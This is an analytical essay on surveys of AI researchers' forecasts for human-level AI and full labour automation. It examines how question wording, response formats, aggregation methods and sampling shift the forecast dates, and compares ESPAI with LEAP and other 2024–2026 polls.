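Several events between the two surveys may have moved the forecasts. The usual explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 the following March, Google released Bard, Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and many prominent researchers signed a short statement on the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, said publicly that they had changed their minds about how soon human-level AI might come. Governments also started to discuss regulation, though the American executive order that Grace and colleagues cite came on 30 October, six days after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced the answers.

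The four added venues explain little of the shift. The 50% year for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year between authors from those venues and authors from NeurIPS and ICML. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year shift between the surveys.

A change in where respondents came from doesn't explain the shift in forecasts either. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share had risen by 20 percentage points between the surveys, the overall date would have moved by only about two years.

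Question format is another possible explanation for the shift, because people who are given fixed years give later dates than people who are given fixed probabilities. In 2023 the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group after 17. Even the 34 years is less than the 37 for the whole 2022 sample, though over a year of that difference is just the time that passed between the surveys. This comparison understates the shift, because the 37 years includes 2022 respondents who were given fixed probabilities. Yuen's test, which compares like with like, gave a shift of 12.5 years.

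So researchers' stated views did change, and the remaining question is why. Here the pattern across tasks is some help. Of the 32 tasks, seven show a shift that is statistically significant on its own, where chance would produce one or two. All seven moved earlier, and five of them involve language or speech:

- translating speech in a new language with the help of subtitled films
- transcribing speech in a noisy room
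- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- writing a bestseller.

The other two are making a video of a scene from a new angle and beating human runners with a two-legged robot. The list includes no games. In the published figures, the average expected wait fell by about 2.7 years for the eleven language and speech tasks and by about 0.8 years for the seven game-playing tasks. Since roughly a year and a quarter had passed, the expected dates for the games had not moved any earlier.

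This pattern is what one would expect if language models caused the shift. But the grouping is rough and was made after the fact, and the figures come only from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. Forecasts for two of the things ChatGPT did best, writing simple Python code and writing high-school history essays, did not move significantly. They may have had little room to move, because respondents already expected both quite soon.

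The open letters seem a weaker explanation. Both were about danger, so if they had swayed many respondents, estimates of danger might have risen too. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. It is possible that the letters persuaded people that AI was close but not that it was dangerous, though that would be odd.

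The surveys can't isolate ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. They provide only one measurement before all these events and one after, and there is no comparison group because every AI researcher lived through all of them. The surveys can't show whether opinion jumped in December 2022, jumped again with GPT-4, or shifted steadily over the whole period. They also can't separate what researchers learned from the systems from what they picked up from colleagues and newspapers. The headline comparison is between two samples, not between the same people's answers at two dates. A panel like the one AI Impacts contacted again in 2022, but surveyed in both 2022 and 2023, would show how many individuals changed their minds and by how much, including whether most moved a little or a minority moved by decades.

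The simplest remedy would have been to ask respondents what had changed their minds, or what they thought had. thezvi wanted the next survey to include this question and suggested running it after six months instead of a year. Such self-reports aren't very reliable, but they would at least distinguish people who had used GPT-4 for a week from people who had only read about it.

The release of capable chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, was probably the main cause of the thirteen-year shift in the forecast date. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, such as that ChatGPT alone caused the whole shift.

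### The researchers' own sense of pace

A more direct explanation for the earlier dates might be that researchers had seen their field speed up. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first.

The figures were much the same in earlier surveys, so this probably isn't the effect of a remarkable year. In 2022, 56% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and the 2016 share was higher than in either later survey. Researchers already sensed an acceleration in 2016, so that sense can't explain why their forecast dates suddenly moved in 2023. The question is also badly suited to detecting a recent burst of progress. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the second half began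 around the spring of 2021, and more than half of it came before ChatGPT.

The same block of questions gives a third estimate of when human-level AI might come, besides the direct answers on HLMI and FAOL. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area, and how much of the distance that separated it from human-level ability when they started had been covered since. For example, if someone has worked in speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a quarter of the distance in that time, the whole distance would take 20 years at that pace, with 15 still to come. The median projection was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

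The projection assumes constant progress, but most respondents reported acceleration, so on that count 19 years is too long. The formula in the appendix, time divided by the fraction covered, gives the total time to reach human level, including the time already spent. If Grace and colleagues applied it as printed, the time left would be even shorter. On the other hand, one area reaching human level is a much smaller event than HLMI. Some respondents' areas are abilities, such as speech recognition, and others are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how many of either must succeed before machines can do everything. The projection is also not an independent check on the 2047 date, because both come from the same pool of people, and someone who feels that human-level AI is near will probably also feel that their own field has come a long way.

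## How question wording, averaging and who answers change the date

News reports and papers usually cite the October 2023 survey for a single date, 2047. The survey also yields 2040, 2057, 2073 and 2116, depending on which question respondents saw, whether they gave years or probabilities, and how the analyst combined their answers.

| Event | Answers used | How the analyst combined them | 50% year |
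|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities only | Mean of probabilities | 2040 |
| HLMI | Both formats | Mean of probabilities | 2047 |
| HLMI | Fixed years only | Mean of probabilities | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Both formats | Median | 2073 |
| FAOL | Both formats | Mean of probabilities | 2116 |

These dates span 76 years, while the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was 13 years.

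### Tasks and occupations

The largest difference comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The 50% year for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 77 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The gap was 56 years in the 2024 round, and the survey team still could not explain it, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

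Respondents received one of the two questions at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues reason that if respondents took the two questions to mean the same thing, the gap is a framing effect, in which different wording produces different answers. But respondents may have thought tasks and occupations were less closely connected than the definitions imply.

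The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, and the FAOL question didn't, but this can't be the main cause of the gap. The aggregate chance of HLMI by 2051 is a little over 50%, while the chance of FAOL is only 20%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe that some disaster would delay the machines in about three of every five futures where they would otherwise be ready by 2051.

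The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. FAOL respondents had just estimated when one of the last jobs would be automated, so to be consistent they couldn't give an earlier date for *all* occupations. HLMI respondents weren't asked to do this first and could answer from a general impression of AI progress.

Even so, question order is probably not the whole explanation, because in 2023 the 50% years for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the one for HLMI, although HLMI covers every task in both jobs. People seem to give later dates for a named job than for "every task", perhaps because a named job makes them think of specific obstacles. Asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question would show how much the order matters.

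The 2047 and 2116 forecasts both cover all physical work by definition, so they are not separate dates for software and robots. When the 2023 respondents named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Most of these are desk jobs, and no manual trade made the top five. Respondents also expected machines to replace truck drivers and surgeons before AI researchers. The late FAOL date therefore seems to reflect difficult mental work more than manual work, and it is weak evidence of how far robots lag behind software.

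Another misreading appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. The FAOL question, like the HLMI question, told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A deployment requirement would have explained a long delay, since firms can take decades to adopt a technology.

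### Years or probabilities

Question format matters less than the choice of event, but it still doubles the forecast wait. The published 24-year wait for HLMI combines 17 years from the fixed-probabilities group (875 people) with 34 years from the fixed-years group (837). The organisers assigned the formats at random, so using only one would have moved the published date to 2040 or 2057 without any change in what researchers believed.

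The fixed-years format gave later dates in every round from 2016 to 2023, for narrower milestones as well as HLMI. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salesperson. Respondents asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

The median raw answers show the same effect before any curve-fitting or averaging across people.

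| Event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period asked about |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. One likely reason is that the fixed-probabilities questions are worded as if the event will happen. Respondents give the year when the chance will reach 90%, so a doubter has to write in "never" or name a year they don't believe in. In the fixed-years format, the same doubter can enter 0% for all three years. The years in the question may also work as hints, since someone who sees "40 years" may take it as a reasonable length of time to consider.

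Neither format is obviously right, because respondents probably had no worked-out probability curve for either to record. They made up numbers when asked, and the numbers depended on how the question was put.

The table also shows that the answers only weakly support the date of 2116. In the fixed-years format, at least half of the FAOL respondents gave a chance of 10% or less even for the longest period, the 50 years to 2073. Estimates for later years come from the fitted curve.

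### Means and medians

The date also depends on the analyst's choices. In December 2024 AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, along with open-source code that lets anyone vary the method. He made four changes: he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, took the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean, fitted curves that pass through all three of a person's points, and showed the spread of opinion around the result.

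| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own rerun, which gives 2110 where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

Merging the questions accounts for almost all of the shift from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his other settings to each question separately, the 50% years were very close to the published ones. Using medians mainly changes the two ends of the curve.

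The mean and the median differ because opinion is skewed. For the next few decades, most people give FAOL a chance near zero, but a minority give it a high chance. That minority raises the mean, while the median depends only on the middle answer. Among people who gave a chance of FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was 10%. By 2500, most of the fitted curves are near 100%, and a minority near zero hold the mean down, so the original method does not reach an 80% chance until 2843. The median therefore starts below the mean and later overtakes it, rising from a low to a high chance over a shorter period. HLMI shows a milder version of the same pattern, with a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the first ten years.

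A steeper curve can make experts seem to agree more than they do. The merged forecast rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI under the original method, even though it combines two questions with very different answers. This happens because the median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. For 2080 and 2100, FAOL respondents split into a large cluster near zero and another near 100%. With a split like that, the median can also move a long way if a few people change sides.

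Statisticians often recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and converts the result back. This gives confident answers more weight than the ordinary mean does. Suppose one person says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric method drops to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the second person has good reason to be so sure.

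The method fails on the survey data because so many respondents are certain. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many people entered those values themselves. A single 0% makes the product zero, so one person's answer can override more than a thousand others. A single 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined forecast 100%. If both occur in the same year, the result is undefined.

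Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1%. This lets the geometric method run, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff, and the data provide no basis for choosing one. The ordinary mean behaves roughly like the geometric method with all answers below 10% raised to 10% and all answers above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers this an extreme degree of distrust in the answers, since the survey itself asked people for the years in which their probabilities would reach 10% and 90%.

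He reports "very high" confidence that showing the spread of opinion is an improvement, "high" confidence in the more flexible curves, "moderate" confidence in merging the two questions, and "very low" confidence in using medians. He chose the median largely for convenience, because taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability.

He argues for merging more for readers' sake than for statistical reasons. Among 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If most people will remember one number, he would rather that number reflect both questions than whichever one the writer preferred.

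This is a fair complaint about how people use the survey, but it does not make 2073 the true date. The merged figure depends on giving the two questions equal weight. Adamczewski had to resample the FAOL answers to do this, because 1,714 people answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL. Weighting every respondent equally would have given an earlier date. Anyone who thinks earlier questions distorted the FAOL answers has good reason to give those answers even less weight.

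### Who replied

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, which is not unusual for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate distorts the forecast date only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

The usual objection is that researchers who are worried about AI, or fascinated by its future, are more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it, and they might well expect human-level AI sooner. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents, sending at least four reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". When asked how much they had previously thought about the subject, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about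 when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

They then looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with the answers about HLMI.

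People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. About 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known took their first degree in Asia. Correcting for the lower response rate raises that share to about 46%, which brings the date forward by less than a year.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Some critics had suggested that sceptics gave up when they saw questions about extinction. She answers that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages, with extinction mentioned only on the third. She accepts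 that some people refuse because of their opinions and that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of these researchers to matter much. When AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey why they had done so, only 12 replied, two of whom objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of such machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample. This evidence concerns the risk estimates, which most critics had attacked, and doesn't show that interested and uninterested researchers agree on dates.

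A rough calculation can limit how far this problem could shift the dates. Suppose a tenth of the HLMI respondents were enthusiasts who gave it a 90% chance by 2047, and that none of them belonged in the sample. Since the overall figure was 50%, the other nine-tenths must have averaged about 46%. The aggregate curve climbs by at least half a point a year on average after 2047, so removing the enthusiasts would delay the 50% year by less than a decade. This assumption is harsh, because a representative sample would include some enthusiasts. Even so, the delay is smaller than the shift from switching between the two question formats.

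The calculation doesn't cover people the survey never reached. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. More reminders or higher payments can't correct for that. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant people answer differently. That would be a better test of non-response than comparing job titles and citation counts.

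### Which comparisons hold

Most of these problems don't undermine the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same definition in both years, split respondents evenly between the two formats, and averaged probabilities in the same way. If the fixed-years format makes dates too late, it did so in both rounds, and most of the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. The same reasoning supports the fall in the FAOL date, though the size of that fall is less certain.

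Comparisons within one round, such as the 11-year difference between respondents who studied in Asia and the rest, are also fairly safe if everyone answered the same question. It is not safe to compare HLMI in one round with FAOL in another, or the survey's 2047 with a date from a poll that used only one format. Adamczewski's 2073 and the published 2060 for 2022 come from different methods, so setting them side by side would wrongly suggest that researchers had become more pessimistic. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, so any new series would need the older rounds recalculated in the same way.

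Subtracting one round from another removes a bias only if the bias stays the same size. The response rate changed little between 2022 and 2023 but fell to 10% in 2024. Comparisons with the 2024 round therefore depend more on the assumption that the same kinds of people kept replying.

A date from a single survey round depends on how the question was asked and how the answers were combined, because there is no second round for those effects to cancel against. The 2047 date comes from asking about tasks rather than occupations, giving equal weight to two question formats whose answers differ by 17 years, and using the mean rather than the median. Anyone quoting it should at least name the event and give the range between the two formats. For HLMI in 2023, that range was an even chance by 2040 or by 2057, depending on how the question was asked.

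## Surveys and expert panels from late 2024 to 2026

The fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) took place in December 2024, fourteen months after the third, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the one for full automation of labour (FAOL) from 2116 to 2098. In polls of other groups since then, answers about when AGI will arrive range from "it already exists" to the late 2050s.

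### The 2024 survey

The organisers used the same six publication venues as in 2023. Portfolio reports that they wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published there in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They then removed the people they had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who replied, and analysed the other 1,580. Many of the 19,874 invitations probably went to the wrong people too, so dividing 1,580 by 19,874 would understate the response rate. AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

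The expected wait for HLMI fell by 25%, from 24 years to 18, and the wait for FAOL fell by 20%, from 93 years to 74. The wait for HLMI had fallen by 35% over a similar interval between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. At the end of 2024, researchers were still moving their forecasts earlier, but more slowly than in the year between those two rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates narrowed because respondents expected both sooner, not because their answers had become more consistent. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, people asked about occupations expected to wait about four times as long as people asked about tasks.

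Chance could explain part of the five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers, their 95% margin was about plus or minus five years, largely because the 2022 sample was small. If the same share of people answered the HLMI question in 2024 as in 2023, and their answers were as widely spread, a similar comparison of 2023 and 2024 would have a margin of about four years. The expected wait fell by six years, including the one year that passed between surveys, so the shift is probably real but its size is uncertain.

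The drop in the response rate, from 15% to 10%, is another possible cause. Suppose that nobody changed their mind, and that the date moved only because a third of the people who would have replied in 2023 did not reply in 2024. The 2023 curve gives HLMI roughly a 41% chance by 2042. For the remaining two-thirds to average 50%, the third who did not reply would have to average about 23%. Nothing in the 2023 comparison of respondents with non-respondents suggests a difference that large.

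The survey probably under-represents staff at the frontier AI companies. Including more of them would likely make the date earlier, since they see models before release and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. It is unclear how much earlier, because employees may not share their employers' views.

For the 2022 round, Portfolio's account of the new results uses the figure of 2059 from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* rather than the later figure of 2060. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is therefore 12 years instead of 13.

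A bigger problem is that the answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and in the meantime other writers had to rely on the previous round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, gives 2047 as the latest date from a large expert survey, more than a year after researchers had supplied answers that imply 2042. By late 2026, the 2042 date left out nearly two years of progress. The date has moved too unevenly to correct for this by extending the trend. It barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier, and then another five. If the last shift, five years in fourteen months, had continued at the same pace until autumn 2026, it would put HLMI at about 2034.

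### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tracks opinion much more often. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters, a wider range of people than the ESPAI, which invites only researchers who have published AI papers.

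Panellists answered the AGI question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median year of 2047, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Without that assumption, the experts' overall chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% in about 2057. The 2057 date is a linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2065.

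LEAP's forecast for AGI is fifteen years later than the ESPAI's 2042 forecast for HLMI. This is odd because LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require robots, while HLMI must also do all physical work. The LEAP panellists had also seen about sixteen more months of progress.

LEAP's stricter human standard, a 90th-percentile professional, explains some of this, although its looser limits on cost and failures pull the other way.

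The wording probably matters more. LEAP defines AGI by occupation, the framing that produces the later dates in the ESPAI. A panellist who reads "every primarily non-physical occupation" may look for the one that would be hardest to automate, such as judge or head teacher. LEAP's date of about 2057 falls between the ESPAI's 2042 for tasks and its 2098 for occupations.

Panellists who expected their colleagues to be slow to agree would have added a few more years to their forecasts. LEAP also let doubters give a low chance of AGI this century before naming a year, an option missing from the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions.

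The mix of people is a weaker explanation. Economists and policy researchers may well expect AGI later than machine-learning authors do, but the superforecasters, most of whom presumably don't build AI systems either, gave a slightly earlier year than the experts.

Answers to another question in the same wave support the idea that the definition is strict. Panellists forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10. They gave a lower chance, about 20%, that their colleagues will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because the 20% comes from medians, while the 35% is a mean, which a minority with high estimates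 can raise. Still, many of the experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

The institute had asked the same question about impact in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Their answers show how individuals changed their minds, which is evidence the ESPAI lacks for 2022 and 2023. Over the nine months between the surveys, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

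These forecasts are about impact, so they can't be converted into arrival dates for HLMI. But they are a reason to doubt that researchers' HLMI dates have kept moving as fast as they did in 2023.

### What people expect by 2030

A 50% year for AGI gives little idea of what forecasters expect sooner. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They recruited the company employees from the organisations that build frontier models, which are the people the ESPAI is probably short of. Each respondent divided 100% between three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

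- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and research that used to take years takes months or days.

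Each scenario also includes some progress in robotics. An ability counts only if AI can match people on cost and reliability, but it does not have to be in use.

On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance, and the median respondent in all five groups expected substantial advances by 2030. This is consistent with LEAP's much later date for AGI, because an AI that can do a week's programming but can't run a laboratory or a law practice would fit the moderate scenario and fall far short of LEAP's definition.

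The figure of 61.4% should be read with some caution, because people tend to spread their probabilities over whatever options they see. A respondent with no opinion who gave each of the three scenarios a third would have put 67% on moderate or rapid progress, which is close to the economists' average. That average could reflect considered judgement, but it could also reflect a good deal of guesswork.

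LEAP's first wave included a similar question with three scenarios for 2030. Critics objected that respondents who thought even the slow scenario was too fast still had to choose it, which makes sceptics look less sceptical than they are. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that respondents might disagree with the descriptions and told them to pick the closest, but these sceptics still had no option that matched their view.

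A second problem with the LEAP question was how the institute reported the answers. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match, and the average expert answered 23%. The report originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress, which can be a very different number. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, since people disagree about which label fits. The institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, after a reader using the name titotal and others pointed out the error, according to comments on the post.

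Karger and colleagues also found that economists can expect very capable AI without expecting it to transform the economy. The economists forecast annual GDP growth of 3.5% if the rapid scenario comes true, compared with a median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. They cite slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the time earlier general-purpose technologies took to affect growth. Disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views on how fast AI would improve. An economist's modest growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that they expect AGI to come late.

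### Polls of other groups

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) shared their forecasts before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The mean was only a year later, whereas in the older surveys a few very late answers pulled the mean away from the median.

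These people are not typical of AI researchers, and they see more danger in AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Respondents to the 2024 ESPAI gave a median of 10% for a similar question with no end date, according to Portfolio, up from 5% in 2023. Someone who expects AGI within a decade has more reason to work on its risks than someone who expects it in 2080, so a gathering of safety leaders will include few people who expect it that late. The 59 also include only attendees who agreed to have their answers made public.

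But they have thought about the question far more than the typical ESPAI respondent. The early date could mean that studying the evidence closely leads people to shorter timelines, or that people with shorter timelines are more likely to study it closely. We can't tell which from a single poll, but it would help to know what the same people believed before they started working on AI safety.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer fell between 2029 and 2031. 3.9% thought it impossible.

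The 22.3% is 23 of 103 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn this small sample at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning could count as a researcher, even if their papers had not been peer-reviewed.

The definition was also easier to meet than LEAP's. The poll described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. "A wide range" is much less than every office job, and the poll set no limit on cost. Two researchers who agree about what the models of October 2026 can do could still disagree about AGI, with one saying it already exists and the other expecting it in 2035.

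Of the same respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% said that today's methods are enough. In a larger 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, 76% of 475 respondents similarly doubted that scaling up current approaches (training larger models with more data and computing power) would produce AGI.

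The AAAI question was about the method for reaching AGI, not the date, although people often cite the result as evidence that researchers expect AGI to be far off. The Cybernews figures show that someone can expect AGI soon and still think it needs a new method. About 68 of the 103 respondents thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. What counts as a "current approach" also changes as laboratories adopt new methods, so the AAAI survey's 76% may have little bearing on the systems of late 2026.

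The largest survey of AI researchers in this period gives no date for human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes to AI, partly to find out whether their views match a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices and full of extreme promises and threats. Most earlier surveys had asked for predictions, and asking researchers only when machines will match people and whether they will kill everyone can make those look like the field's main concerns. When O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents name their own chief worry, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the ESPAI, about half of the respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of at least 10%. The two results are compatible, because someone can take such a risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation from day to day.

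AI Impacts criticises this survey because its response rate was 4%, its organisers selected the population themselves, and they apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. These fair objections weaken any claim that the survey represents the field better than the ESPAI does, but they don't address the complaint about predictions. Katja Grace responds to that complaint by arguing that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed up its development, and that well-informed people's stated guesses are usually better than the decision-makers' unstated ones. She also accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Her argument justifies asking for dates, but it would also justify asking about many other things.

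### Where the differences come from

| Group | When they answered | Event | 50% year or median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 authors at six AI venues (ESPAI) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
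| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

The definition of the event makes the largest measurable difference to the forecasts. Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, though they came from the same pool of people in the same month, so neither the population nor the date can explain the gap. It is larger than the gap between the Cybernews researchers and the LEAP experts, who differ in almost every way.

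When the question stays the same, who answers it matters much less. LEAP's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart, and even the regional gap in the 2023 ESPAI was only about a decade. Karger and colleagues likewise found more disagreement within their five groups than between them, although they were comparing economic forecasts, not dates for AGI. Members of the public stand out somewhat, as Portfolio reports that they expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

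The safety leaders are probably an exception. They answered about two months before the LEAP experts, but their date is about 24 years earlier than LEAP's overall date, and 17 years earlier than LEAP's date assuming AGI comes this century. The two months between the surveys can't explain that difference, and LEAP's strict definition can explain only part of it. Almost all the safety leaders work on risks from advanced AI, so selection probably had a large effect.

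The ESPAI is still the best measure of the effect of timing. Its HLMI date moved by five years in fourteen months. At that rate, the timing of a survey matters about as much as whether the respondents are experts or superforecasters, and much less than whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Timing could explain why a poll from October 2026 gives a somewhat earlier date than one from 2024, but not why two polls from the same spring differ by decades.

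Comparing groups also hides how unsure each forecaster is. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median LEAP expert gives a 25% chance that the panel will recognise it by 2039 and a 25% chance that it will do so after 2065. That 26-year range is wider than the gap between the safety leaders' date and LEAP's.

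## What company heads and prominent researchers have predicted since 2022

The heads of the leading AI companies give earlier dates than almost any surveyed group. Most of them expect AI to match people at mental work between 2026 and the mid-2030s. Published AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also covers physical work, by 2042. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneers, moved their forecasts much earlier in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think language models lack something essential, so they expect a longer wait, a different kind of system, or both.

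### The statements

Almost all of these forecasts come from interviews, essays and social-media posts. One of the few times company heads were questioned about a date they had predicted earlier was at a Davos session in January 2026, for which the World Economic Forum published a transcript. The editor of *The Economist* reminded Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they had said in Paris a year before, and asked whether they stood by it.

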